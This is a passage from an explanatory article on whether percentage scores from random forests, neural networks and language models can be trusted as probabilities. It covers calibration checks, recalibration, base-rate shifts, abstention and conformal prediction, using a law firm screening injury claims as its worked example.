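The cases missing from each sample can also be used to test the forest, which is called out-of-bag testing. For each past case, the algorithm counts only the votes of trees trained without it, about 180 in a forest of 500, and compares the result with the label. Breiman cites earlier work in which this was as accurate as using a separate test set of the same size. The test can still overstate accuracy for a law firm. If two patients complain about the same surgeon and the firm accepts both cases, a tree may train on one file and be tested on the other, which is easier than judging a case against a surgeon who isn't in the training data.

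### Two percentages from the same forest

If the full forest has 500 trees and 410 of them vote to accept the bus driver's case, the vote share is 410/500, or 82 per cent.

A forest can also average the share of accepted cases in the leaves that the driver reaches. Suppose that in the 410 trees that vote for him, an average of 70 per cent of the past cases in his leaf were acceptances, and that in the other 90 trees the average was 20 per cent. The leaf average is

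(410 × 0.70 + 90 × 0.20) / 500 = 0.61

The same forest therefore gives the same driver 82 per cent when it counts votes and 61 per cent when it averages the leaf percentages. Counting votes rounds each tree's answer to yes or no, so a tree with 51 per cent in its leaf counts as much as one with 100 per cent. Averaging keeps that difference. With a cut-off of 70 per cent, the choice of method would decide whether the firm continued with his case.

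Counting the trees' votes and averaging their probabilities give the same result if every leaf is pure, because each tree's answer is then 0 or 1, as Louppe notes in the thesis *Understanding Random Forests* (2014). Otherwise the result depends on the software. Kalman and Moscovich report in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) that Apache Spark and the R packages randomForest and ranger count votes, as Breiman did, while scikit-learn, cuML and WEKA average the probabilities.

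Kalman and Moscovich also tested this in practice by growing 30 forests on each of 27 datasets with scikit-learn's default settings. Switching from averages to votes changed essentially no classifications. On 26 of the datasets, at least 99 per cent of the individual trees' answers were exactly 0 or 1. On the other, a sepsis dataset, only 13 per cent were exactly 0 or 1, though most of the rest were close.

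This is only partly reassuring for a firm that displays a percentage. Kalman and Moscovich tested which side of 50 per cent each case fell on, and two methods can agree about that while giving different scores. The default settings also let each tree keep splitting until no further split is possible. If a firm required at least 20 past cases in every leaf, some leaves would contain cases with different outcomes, and the two scores could differ more. Nobody outside Fletchers knows which method produced the percentages in its first version.

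Neither percentage is necessarily the chance that lawyers would accept the case. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, note that a forest of 500 trees needs only 251 correct votes to classify a case correctly, and any further correct votes make no difference to the classification. If the trees are nearly identical, almost all will vote the same way, and the share voting to accept will be close to 0 or 100 per cent even when the evidence is weak.

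They demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated cases. Each case had 50 features, but only one affected the label, and the true chance of a positive label was either 30 or 70 per cent. When the algorithm considered 30 features at each split, the forest's scores clustered around 30 and 70 per cent, as they should. When it considered only one feature at each split, the scores moved towards 50 per cent. Both forests had an error rate of 30 per cent, the lowest possible, so a firm that checked only how often its forest was right would not notice that the scores were wrong. Using the leaf average instead of the vote share didn't solve the problem.

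When trees grow until their leaves are pure, a leaf can also end up with a single past case, so that each tree estimates a probability from a sample of one. *Risk estimation and risk prediction using machine-learning methods* warns that averaging these estimates does not necessarily produce correct probabilities, and that the leaves of a random forest need to stay somewhat mixed.

### The network's route to 82 per cent

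A neural network can start with the same row of numbers. Suppose it uses three of them for the bus driver: weeks off work divided by ten (1.6), whether the hospital admitted a mistake (0) and whether his statement contains the word "burst" (1). Dividing the weeks by ten keeps the inputs on a similar scale.

The network passes these numbers to a layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called a bias. If the total is negative, the unit's output is 0. A tiny network with two units might calculate:

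- Unit A: (1.0 × 1.6) + (0.5 × 0) + (0.4 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5
- Unit B: (0.5 × 1.6) − (1.0 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.5

The last step combines the two outputs, again with weights and a bias, into a single number *z*:

*z* = (1.2 × 1.5) − (0.8 × 0.5) + 0.1 = 1.5

This number could be anything from a large negative to a large positive value. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

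1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82

A *z* of 0 gives 50 per cent, −1.5 gives 18 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. Because *z* is the logarithm of the odds, a *z* of 1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favour of acceptance.

The logistic regression that Bevan and colleagues used is the same calculation without the middle layer. It puts a single weighted sum of the inputs through the sigmoid, so an extra week off work always adds the same amount to *z*. A neural network's middle layer lets the effect of one fact depend on another, so a long absence can count for more when the hospital has admitted a mistake. A real network might have hundreds of units in several layers, and its weights would be hard to interpret individually.

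### How training moves the weights

The weights start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty. For a model that predicts one of two answers, the usual penalty is log loss. If *p* is the network's score for a past case, the penalty is −ln(*p*) when the lawyers accepted the case and −ln(1 − *p*) when they declined it.

Suppose a past file has the same inputs as the bus driver's, so the network gives it 82 per cent. The log loss penalty is 0.20 if the lawyers accepted that case and 1.70 if they declined it. If the network had given a declined case 99 per cent, the penalty would be 4.6, so the penalty rises steeply when the network is confident and wrong.

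The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would change the penalty. With log loss and a sigmoid, the slope of the penalty with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a declined one. For the declined file, the slope is 0.82. The slope for Unit A's final weight is 0.82 times that unit's output of 1.5, or about 1.23. The algorithm moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the weight falls from 1.2 to about 1.08. Unit B's weight moves from −0.80 to −0.84, and the bias falls from 0.10 to about 0.02.

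These three changes lower *z* from 1.5 to 1.21, which lowers the score for the same inputs from 82 to 77 per cent. If the lawyers had accepted the file, the score would have risen by only about one point, because it was already close to 100 per cent. The algorithm also works backwards to adjust the weights in earlier layers, a procedure called backpropagation, and repeats the whole process over many past cases.

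The network's percentage is easier to justify as a probability than a count of votes, because the network is trained to minimise log loss. If lawyers accepted 82 of 100 past cases with identical inputs, the average penalty for those cases is lowest when the score is 82 per cent. But training minimises the penalty only for the cases in the training data. A large network can almost memorise those cases, and training then lowers the penalty further by pushing the scores towards 0 and 100 per cent. This also pushes the scores for new callers towards those extremes.

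### What a 50 per cent score can hide

Suppose two new enquiries both score 50 per cent. The first closely resembles a hundred of the firm's past cases, and its lawyers accepted half of those. The second comes from a woman injured during robot-assisted surgery, and the firm has never handled a case like it.

Researchers call the doubt about the first enquiry aleatoric uncertainty. The facts on the form don't settle the matter, and more past cases of the same kind wouldn't help, though another fact about this client might. The doubt about the robot case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data and would shrink with more cases like that one. A lawyer would want to know which kind she was looking at, because she should ask the client another question if the uncertainty is aleatoric and probably ignore the score if it is epistemic.

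Disagreement within a forest can help her to tell them apart. Let *p* now be the share of accepted cases in the leaf that an enquiry reaches in one tree, and *P* the average of *p* over all the trees. Then

*P*(1 − *P*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The left side measures the total uncertainty. The average on the right measures how mixed the leaves are, and the variance measures how much the trees' percentages differ. If every tree gives 50 per cent, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from mixed leaves. If half the trees give 10 per cent and half give 90, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from the difference between trees. The forest displays 50 per cent in both cases.

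This method needs leaves that contain more than one class. When the trees grow until every leaf is pure, *p* is always 0 or 1, so all the uncertainty appears as disagreement between trees, whatever its real cause.

A single network gives no such breakdown, but a firm can train several from different random starting weights. Five networks might score the bus driver at 79, 81, 83, 83 and 84 per cent. Another five might give him 55, 62, 97, 97 and 99. Both sets average 82 per cent, but the scores in the second set depend much more on the starting weights.

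Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of units, calculates the score, and repeats this many times with different selections. *BayesJudge* (Azam, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to language models that predict legal judgments from text. It uses the spread of the scores to pick out unreliable predictions for further scrutiny, and reports that this raised accuracy by up to 27 per cent. The texts came from public legal datasets, not from a law firm's phone calls.

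Agreement among the trees is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Kalman and Moscovich point out, the trees share training data and so their votes are not independent. If the firm's form has no field for the surgical robot, all 500 trees may treat the woman's case as an ordinary operation and agree on 90 per cent. Several networks trained on the same table could do the same. Disagreement would warn the lawyer about some unfamiliar cases, but not this one.

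Extreme inputs also affect the two kinds of model differently. Suppose somebody types 160 weeks off work for the bus driver instead of 16. In the small tree, 160 is more than seven, like 16, so his score doesn't change. In the small network, *z* jumps from 1.5 to 13, and the score becomes 99.9998 per cent, even though none of the network's past cases are anywhere near 160 weeks.

A firm could catch some of these cases by checking each enquiry against its old files. Olson and Wyner describe a measure called proximity, which is the share of trees in which two cases land in the same leaf. An enquiry with low proximity to every past case is probably unusual. Proximity only compares facts in the table, though, so it wouldn't reveal the missing robot either.

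### Scores from a language model

Fletchers planned to use models like ChatGPT's in its third version, and a percentage from such a model can mean several things. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function, which extends the sigmoid to many options, then turns these numbers into probabilities.

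Suppose the firm gives the model the bus driver's statement and tells it to answer "accept" or "decline". The model might give "accept" a probability of 74 per cent and "decline" 16 per cent, with the other 10 per cent spread over replies such as "it depends". If the firm leaves out those other replies, the score is 74/90, or 82 per cent. This score is the probability of a word following that particular request, so a differently worded request could change it.

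The firm could instead ask the model how likely the lawyers are to accept the case. If the model writes "82%", it generates those digits as tokens, like any other text. Nothing ensures that they match the probability it would have given to the word "accept". The model might also write "75%" if asked again.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may already determine the verdict, so the probability of the word "accept" can be close to 100 per cent even if another attempt would have ended in "decline". One way to address this is to run the model 50 times and count the verdicts, which gives a vote share like a random forest's. Because the runs all come from the same model, they can repeat the same mistakes, as the trees in a forest can.

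### Which models do best on tables

The random forest is no longer the obvious choice for a table of past cases. For many years, gradient boosting was the usual choice. It also uses trees, but builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The main new alternatives are pretrained tabular models such as Prior Labs' TabPFN, a neural network already trained on many artificial tables. A firm gives TabPFN the past cases, their labels and the new enquiry together, and it predicts the new enquiry's label without changing its weights.

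*TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a public ranking of models for tables, found that pretrained models excelled on smaller datasets. Purucker and colleagues, some of whom work for Prior Labs, then compared 11 models on a more varied set of 142 datasets. Pretrained models were clearly best on half of these, and on another fifth at least one matched the best conventional model. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks still led on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where the new cases come from a source absent from the training data, such as another hospital.

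The gap has since narrowed. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked the new model first of 89 on TabArena, where its strongest version beat the best conventional model in 96 per cent of comparisons. On the more varied datasets, carefully tuned neural networks still did better on large tables, grouped data and predictions about later periods. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on grouped data and predictions about later periods.

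The 70,000 cases that Noah Milton mentioned in 2024 fall below that line, so a firm of Fletchers' size could reasonably try a pretrained model today. It should test the model on enquiries that arrived after the training cases, because it would be using the model on new enquiries. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of pretrained models have assumed that new cases resemble the old ones, which often isn't true. A forest or an ordinary network has the same problem if the firm starts advertising for a new kind of claim.

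Language models have a narrower advantage on tables. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds that they do best when labelled cases are extremely scarce, and that boosted trees overtake them at much lower cost as labels accumulate. A language model might therefore help with the first few surgical-robot claims, but it is less useful on a table with tens of thousands of labelled cases.

These rankings are also of little use for judging the percentage itself. For questions with two possible answers, Purucker and colleagues scored each model by how well it placed positive cases above negative ones. If a model halved all its percentages, giving the bus driver 41 instead of 82, its place in such a ranking would stay the same.

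## Whether an 80 per cent score is right 80 per cent of the time

A firm that wants to know whether its percentages are right needs to check the model's calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every score *p* that it gives,

P(*Y* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*

where *Y* is 1 if the case turns out positive and 0 if it doesn't. Of all the cases that a calibrated model scores at 80 per cent, 80 per cent turn out positive. For the bus driver, "positive" means that the firm's lawyers would accept his case, though a firm could also train a model to predict which cases win.

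### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose a model scores every case the lawyers accept at 60 per cent and every case they decline at 40 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, it never makes a mistake, and it ranks every accepted case above every declined one. It is still badly calibrated, because the lawyers accepted all the cases it scored at 60 per cent rather than 60 in every hundred.

A model can also be calibrated but useless. If lawyers accept 30 per cent of enquiries, a model that gives every caller a score of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but lawyers can't use it to decide which callers to ring back. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 60 per cent chance of a home win whichever teams are playing.

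Calibration also describes groups rather than individuals. A hundred people who score 82 per cent might include fifty whose cases the lawyers would certainly accept and fifty with a 64 per cent chance of acceptance. The average is 82 per cent, so the model is calibrated, but the score is wrong for every person. Shaker and Hüllermeier note that getting the probability right for each individual is very difficult in practice. A firm can at least check calibration separately for each kind of case. If it accepts all the birth injury claims that score 80 per cent but only 60 per cent of the dental claims with the same score, an equal mix of the two will look perfectly calibrated.

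### Checking the scores against a table

To check calibration, a firm needs scores for past cases that it didn't use in training, and the lawyers' decisions on those cases. Suppose it has 1,000 such cases and sorts them into five bands by score.

| Score | Enquiries | Average score | Accepted | Share accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 8% | 48 | 12% | 4 |
| 20–40% | 250 | 30% | 80 | 32% | 2 |
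| 40–60% | 150 | 50% | 72 | 48% | 2 |
| 60–80% | 100 | 70% | 60 | 60% | 10 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 90% | 75 | 75% | 15 |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share accepted on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points for the top two bands lie well below the diagonal because the model's scores for those cases were too high. The point for the lowest band lies slightly above it.

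The expected calibration error, or ECE, summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

0.40 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.10 × 15 = 4.9 percentage points

The problem doesn't show in the overall averages, because the errors at the top and bottom nearly cancel out. The average of all 1,000 scores is 34.2 per cent, and the lawyers accepted 33.5 per cent of the cases. The ECE also understates the problem for a firm that automatically accepts everything above 80 per cent. The gap in that band is 15 points, which should worry the firm, but the band contains only a tenth of the cases and so adds only 1.5 points to the ECE.

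Chance also affects the result. If the true share in a band is 80 per cent, the share in a sample of 100 cases will usually fall between 72 and 88 per cent, and in a sample of 20 between 62 and 98 per cent. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model had a higher measured error than a mediocre one because there were too few cases. The measured error also depends on how the bands are chosen.

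The ECE also rewards a useless model that gives every case the same score. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 models on tables of data in which each case had one of two possible labels. One model gave every case the average and ranked first on a measure closely related to the ECE.

The Brier score avoids this problem. For two possible answers, it is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a declined one. The bus driver's 82 per cent gives a squared error of 0.03 if the lawyers accept his case and 0.67 if they decline it. Like log loss, the Brier score is lowest on average when the model gives the true probability.

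If every case in the table has its band's average score, the model's Brier score is 0.181. Giving every case a score of 33.5 per cent would produce a worse Brier score, 0.223, although the ECE would be zero. Even if the firm corrected every band perfectly, the model's Brier score would only fall to 0.177, because most of it comes from the mixture of accepted and declined cases within each band, which no correction to the scores can separate. A good Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model is calibrated.

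In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing the Brier score before and after a repair. The repair uses only the model's score, so it can't tell good cases from bad ones any better than the model did. If the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved.

All of these checks depend on the lawyers having decided without seeing the score. A lawyer who accepts a case because the screen shows 90 per cent makes the 90 per cent look right. Fletchers has not published a table like this one for SIDSS. If the labels came from its lawyers' ordinary decisions, such a table could make the scores look more accurate than they are.

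### Forests can err in both directions

*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), an influential early study, tested ten kinds of model on eight problems, training each on 4,000 cases. Random forests were well calibrated on some problems, but on five of the eight their scores were too close to the middle of the range.

A random forest tends to score hopeless cases too high because it can give 0 per cent only if every tree votes against the case. If 30 of 500 trees vote for it by chance, the score is 6 per cent, and no tree can vote below zero to compensate. Near 100 per cent, the same effect makes scores too low. Choosing features at random makes both errors worse because it increases the differences between trees.

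Shaker and Hüllermeier found that forests can also give scores that are too extreme. They created artificial cases in which the two classes overlapped heavily, so the true probabilities were close to 50 per cent. Forests with the standard settings overfitted these cases and gave scores too near 0 and 100, though the problem shrank as the number of features grew. Good and bad claims can sound alike in a first phone call to a law firm, so the two classes probably overlap a lot there too, and a firm's forest may give scores that are too extreme.

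Calibration depends heavily on the depth of the trees. On one artificial dataset, Shaker and Hüllermeier limited the trees to two, four or eight successive splits, and four gave the best calibration. With too few splits, a leaf mixes cases that have different chances of the outcome, while with too many, each leaf has so few past cases that its percentage is mostly luck.

They then tried several methods of correcting the scores on 30 real datasets. No method consistently helped, and a forest with well-chosen settings often matched or beat the best of them. Berta and colleagues found something similar in 832 experiments with older models for tabular data, including forests. On average, the best correction method beat about 60 per cent of its competitors, while leaving the scores unchanged beat about 50 per cent. In 2005, correcting the scores had seemed more useful for forests.

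### Neural networks have changed direction

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the small neural networks of 2005 were well calibrated. In 2017, however, Guo and colleagues showed that deeper image-recognition networks were systematically overconfident, and many later studies found the same, as Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner recount in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025).

Hekler and colleagues then tested three more recent image networks and found them underconfident, meaning that their scores were lower than their accuracy. One of these, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2 per cent of the images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4 points. An older network, the Vision Transformer, classified only 81.8 per cent correctly, but its ECE was 3.8 points, so its scores were more reliable.

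Images are very different data from a table of legal enquiries. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests on tables, an ordinary neural network tended to have a worse log loss than the constant guess, probably because it made some confident mistakes. Pretrained models did much better, and one, TabICL, had the best log loss of all 21 models before any repair. A firm that knows only that its tool uses "neural networks" can't tell whether the scores are too high, too low or about right.

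### Language models are overconfident on hard questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had 11 language models answer questions and estimate the probability that their answers were right. On average, the models' confidence was 88 per cent and their accuracy was 79 per cent.

The error depended on how hard the questions were. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6 per cent. On easier science and reading questions, they were usually underconfident. People show the same pattern, possibly because confidence changes too little with difficulty.

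Michael and colleagues also built a test in which they could calculate the true probability. They gave the models a person's sex and current age, asked for the likely age at death, and then asked for the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' answers averaged 34.2 per cent, but the true figure was 9.6 per cent. Models sold as reasoning models did much better on the test as a whole, with an average ECE of 3.7 points compared with 15.0 for the others.

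All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. Still, the models' confidence scores were too high on hard questions, and judging a negligence claim from a short phone call is a hard question.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its method estimates accuracy from the model's internal activity, then steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. A firm could use this method only on a model whose inner workings it can access, which normally rules out models rented over the internet.

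### Three ways to repair a score

The firm can correct the percentages without changing the model. It sets aside some past cases, compares the model's scores with the lawyers' decisions on them, and fits a formula that converts each score into a more accurate one.

Temperature scaling, the simplest method, divides *z*, the logarithm of the odds, by a single number *T*, called the temperature, before the sigmoid turns it into a percentage. If *z* is 3, a temperature of 2 reduces it to 1.5, and the score falls from 95 per cent to 82. If *z* is −3, the score rises from 5 per cent to 18. A temperature below 1 instead makes scores more extreme, which corrects an underconfident network. Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6.

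This never changes the order of the cases, and a score of 50 per cent stays at 50 per cent. The firm would therefore make the same decisions as before with a cut-off of 50 per cent, but with a cut-off of 90 per cent, the case that used to score 95 would no longer pass.

Platt scaling adds a second number. The new score is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

where *a* stretches or shrinks the scores, as a temperature does, and *b* moves them all in one direction. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, a score of 50 per cent becomes 38. This helps when a model is too optimistic about everyone, which temperature scaling can't correct. Some software puts the original percentage into the formula instead of *z*. Berta and colleagues found that this version made the scores of older models for tables worse, while the version with *z* was among the best repairs overall.

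Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular formula, only that a higher old score never leads to a lower new one. Suppose the lawyers accepted 35 of 50 cases that scored about 60 per cent, but only 25 of 50 that scored about 70. The lower-scoring group has the higher acceptance rate, 70 per cent against 50, so the method merges the two groups and gives all 100 cases a score of 60 per cent. Isotonic regression can correct more kinds of error than Platt scaling, but Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that it is more likely to fit chance patterns when data are scarce.

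The cases used for the repair must be new to the model, because its scores for cases it has memorised can't be used to measure its mistakes on new callers. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana set aside 1,000 cases for this. A random forest can use its out-of-bag scores instead, and Shaker and Hüllermeier cite an earlier comparison in which these generally worked better than a separate set.

Correcting the scores can also make them worse. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiments, Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8 per cent of trials, and isotonic regression made it slightly worse on average. Beta calibration, a more flexible method related to Platt scaling, improved it in 67.1 per cent of trials. The strongest models seldom improved. Part of the harm may come from setting aside cases for the correction that the model could otherwise have trained on.

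Berta and colleagues found clearer benefits for newer tabular models. The three best repairs each beat more than 70 per cent of their competitors, while leaving the scores alone beat fewer than half. It makes sense for a firm to try a repair and keep it only if it lowers the Brier score on a third set of cases, not used to fit either the model or the repair.

### When the mix of enquiries changes

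A correction to the scores that works on last year's cases can fail this year even if the model stays the same. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 enquiries a month, of which 300 are acceptable, and its scores are perfectly calibrated, so that of every 100 cases that score 80 per cent, 80 are acceptable.

The firm then advertises on television. It still gets 300 acceptable enquiries a month, but the number of unacceptable ones rises from 700 to 2,700. If the new enquiries resemble the earlier unacceptable ones, there are now 3.86 times as many unacceptable cases at each score. The cases scored at 80 per cent used to include 80 acceptable and 20 unacceptable ones, and now include 80 acceptable and 77 unacceptable ones. An 80 per cent score is therefore right only 51 per cent of the time. The model still ranks cases as well as before, so a check on its ranking would not reveal the problem.

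If the firm knows the new base rate, it can correct for this by dividing the odds by 3.86. A score of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, which the correction reduces to about 1.04 to 1, or 51 per cent. The correction is less reliable for forests. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) examines forests trained after the researchers had discarded many cases of the more common class, a standard way to balance the classes. Even after they corrected the scores with a similar formula, the base rate implied by the scores depended on how many features each split could choose from. Forests with more similar trees give more extreme scores, and the correction doesn't affect extreme and moderate scores equally. A law firm that trains a forest on equal numbers of accepted and declined cases could have the same problem.

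A change in the cases themselves is harder to correct. The firm might start to receive claims about surgical robots, or a court might change what counts as negligence. Hekler and colleagues simulated such a change by blurring and otherwise corrupting images. At the two most severe levels of corruption, every repair made one network, EVA, worse calibrated than it was with no repair. EVA had been underconfident on clean images, so the repairs raised its scores. It made many more mistakes on the corrupted images, so its original, lower scores would have been closer to its actual accuracy.

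The firm therefore needs to redo its table regularly with recent cases. It can do this quickly if the label is the lawyers' decision, which comes within days or weeks, but if the label is whether the claim was won, the result can take years.

### What a wrong percentage costs

For a firm that works on a "no win, no fee" basis, a wrong score can turn an apparent profit into a loss. Suppose the firm receives a fee *F* if it wins and spends *C* on the case either way. If *p* is the chance of winning, its average profit is *pF* − *C*, so it should accept the case when

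*p* > *C* / *F*

With a cost of £12,000 and a fee of £30,000, the cut-off is 40 per cent. This cut-off works only if the score is the chance of winning, not the chance that a lawyer would accept the case.

A case that scores 45 per cent passes, and the firm expects to make 0.45 × £30,000 − £12,000 = £1,500. If the true chance is 35 per cent, it loses £1,500 on average instead. Over 200 such cases, it would expect to earn £300,000 but lose the same amount. The opposite error is just as expensive but harder to see. If a case scores 35 per cent and its true chance is 45 per cent, the firm turns away £1,500 of average profit, and an injured person has to look for another lawyer.

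Errors far from the cut-off don't change which cases the firm should accept. If the cut-off is 40 per cent, a case that scores 95 per cent when its true chance is 82 is worth accepting on either figure. The firm should therefore care most about calibration between about 30 and 50 per cent, and an ECE for the whole range may be a poor guide to calibration there.

The rule is crude because it treats acceptance as a single decision to spend the whole £12,000, whereas a firm can investigate first and then stop. Suppose £3,000 of that sum pays for the medical records and an expert's opinion, and these show for certain whether the claim will win. The firm then makes £18,000 on a good claim and loses only £3,000 on a bad one, so the cut-off for starting an investigation falls to 3,000 / 21,000, or about 14 per cent. No expert is that reliable, so the real cut-off would be between 14 and 40 per cent.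 A firm that applied the 40 per cent cut-off to first phone calls would turn away many claims that were worth investigating.

The rule also leaves out the delay between spending money on a case and receiving the fee years later, and the other cases that the same lawyers could have handled. Most seriously, it leaves out the client's interest. If a smaller claim would bring a fee of only £15,000 for the same work, the cut-off rises to 80 per cent, and a firm following the rule would reject a person with a 75 per cent chance of winning. The firm could account for the client's interest by adding an amount to *F* for the good that a successful claim does. Adding £10,000 would lower the original cut-off from 40 to 30 per cent. Somebody would have to choose that amount, because better calibration can't determine it.

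### Letting the model abstain

A firm doesn't need the model to decide every case. In 1957 C. K. Chow studied the best rule for machines that read printed characters. Under what researchers call Chow's rule, a machine should abstain whenever its best answer has a higher expected loss than asking a person.

Suppose a wrongful acceptance and a wrongful rejection each cost £5,000, and a lawyer's review costs £500 and always gives the right answer. If *p* is the probability that a case should be accepted, rejecting it automatically has an expected cost of *p* × £5,000, which is less than £500 only if *p* is below 10 per cent. Similarly, automatic acceptance is cheaper than review only if *p* is above 90 per cent, so the lawyer reviews the cases in between. If a wrongful rejection costs £20,000 because the client's loss is included, the lower limit falls to 2.5 per cent.

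Chow's rule depends heavily on calibration at the extremes. If cases that score 2 per cent are really acceptable 5 per cent of the time, each automatic rejection costs the firm £1,000 on average, not £400, and saves only the £500 cost of a review. Bevan and colleagues used a simpler sorting scheme, which let the model decide a fixed share of cases at each end of the score range and didn't calculate these costs.

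Models that can abstain are said to make selective predictions. Researchers measure their coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides, and their risk, which is the error rate on those cases. If the model in the table of 1,000 enquiries decides every case with a cut-off of 60 per cent, it disagrees with the lawyers on 265 of them, a risk of 26.5 per cent. If it decides only the cases scored below 20 or above 80 per cent, its coverage falls to half and its risk to 14.6 per cent. Risk counts all errors alike, but 48 of the 73 that remain are wrongful rejections.

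A firm doesn't need calibrated scores if it only wants the model to decide the half of cases where it is most confident. Only the order of the scores matters then, and temperature scaling leaves that order unchanged. The firm does need calibration if it wants to set its limits by cost, as Chow's rule does.

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, tested abstention on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints by individuals against states. Their models used the facts of a case to predict either which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant said the state had violated, or which ones the court found it had violated. The researchers trained the models on about 9,000 cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on about 1,000 from 2017 to 2019. They combined five language models with four training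 methods and four measures of confidence.

The simplest measure of confidence, the model's own highest probability, generally did worst. Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the calculation with different units switched off, did better on all the tasks. One of the models, LegalBERT, was pretrained on European legal texts. When it predicted violations, the wrong prediction had a higher confidence score than the right one in about 15 per cent of the possible pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The best version of dropout reduced this to about 8 per cent, but required running the model ten times for each case.

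The largest model was generally more accurate than its smaller version, but overconfident on the harder tasks. Among the smaller legal models, those trained beforehand on more of this court's judgments had confidence scores that were a worse guide to when they were wrong. Santosh and colleagues suspect that these models had learned accidental patterns in the court's texts. Adding the ECE to the penalty in training made both the predictions and the confidence scores worse.

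The test was easier than screening a phone call in one important respect, because the court writes the summary of the facts and often finishes it only once the outcome is known, so the text may contain hints of the outcome. Azam and colleagues mention an earlier study that predicted judgments from plaintiffs' own complaints and found this harder. The language models were also small and of a type that was already old in 2024. Santosh and colleagues do not recommend using such models in courts.

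Unlike ordinary abstention, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee about how often the model will be wrong. Suppose a firm sets aside 99 past cases and wants to be right at least 90 per cent of the time. For each case, it subtracts from 1 the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gave an accepted case an 82 per cent chance of acceptance, the result is 0.18. The firm sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.65. For each new enquiry, it then keeps every answer the model gives a probability of at least 35 per cent.

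The bus driver's case has 82 per cent for "accept" and 18 for "decline", so only "accept" stays on the list. For a caller with 55 and 45 per cent, both answers stay on the list because the scores are too close to rule out either one, and a lawyer should look at the case. On average, at least 90 per cent of these lists contain the right answer, even if the model is badly calibrated. The guarantee requires only that the new cases come from the same mix as the 99 old ones.

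A guarantee that the list will include the right answer 90 per cent of the time does not mean the model is right in 90 per cent of the cases it decides, because a list with both answers always counts as right. If 400 of 1,000 enquiries get both answers, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the other 600, and the model is then right in only about 83 per cent of those. If only 100 of the 1,000 enquiries are acceptable, the method could wrongly reject all of them and still be right 90 per cent of the time.

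A firm can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for "accept", using only past cases that its lawyers accepted. At least 90 per cent of acceptable claims will then keep "accept" on their list, so the model can't reject them without a lawyer. That figure would also hold during the television campaign, because the extra unacceptable callers don't affect the threshold, though many more of them might reach the lawyers. It would fail if acceptable claims began to look different from past ones.

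## What the score was trained to predict

Calibration checks compare a model's scores with its labels, so they can't show whether the labels were worth predicting. The bus driver's score of 82 per cent could be the chance that the firm's lawyers would accept his case, or the chance that his claim would succeed. A score can be accurate for one and badly wrong for the other.

### Copying the lawyers or predicting the result

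Suppose a firm could see how 1,000 enquiries would end, including the ones it declined.

| | Lawyers accept | Lawyers decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Would fail | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A model that matched these lawyers' decisions every time would reject the same 40 people, a quarter of everyone with a good claim.

Suppose another model accepts 25 of those 40 claims and rejects 25 of the 80 that the lawyers accept and then lose. Its decisions differ from the lawyers' on 50 enquiries and are right every time. But its agreement rate is only 95 per cent, so a firm that judged models by agreement would prefer the copy.

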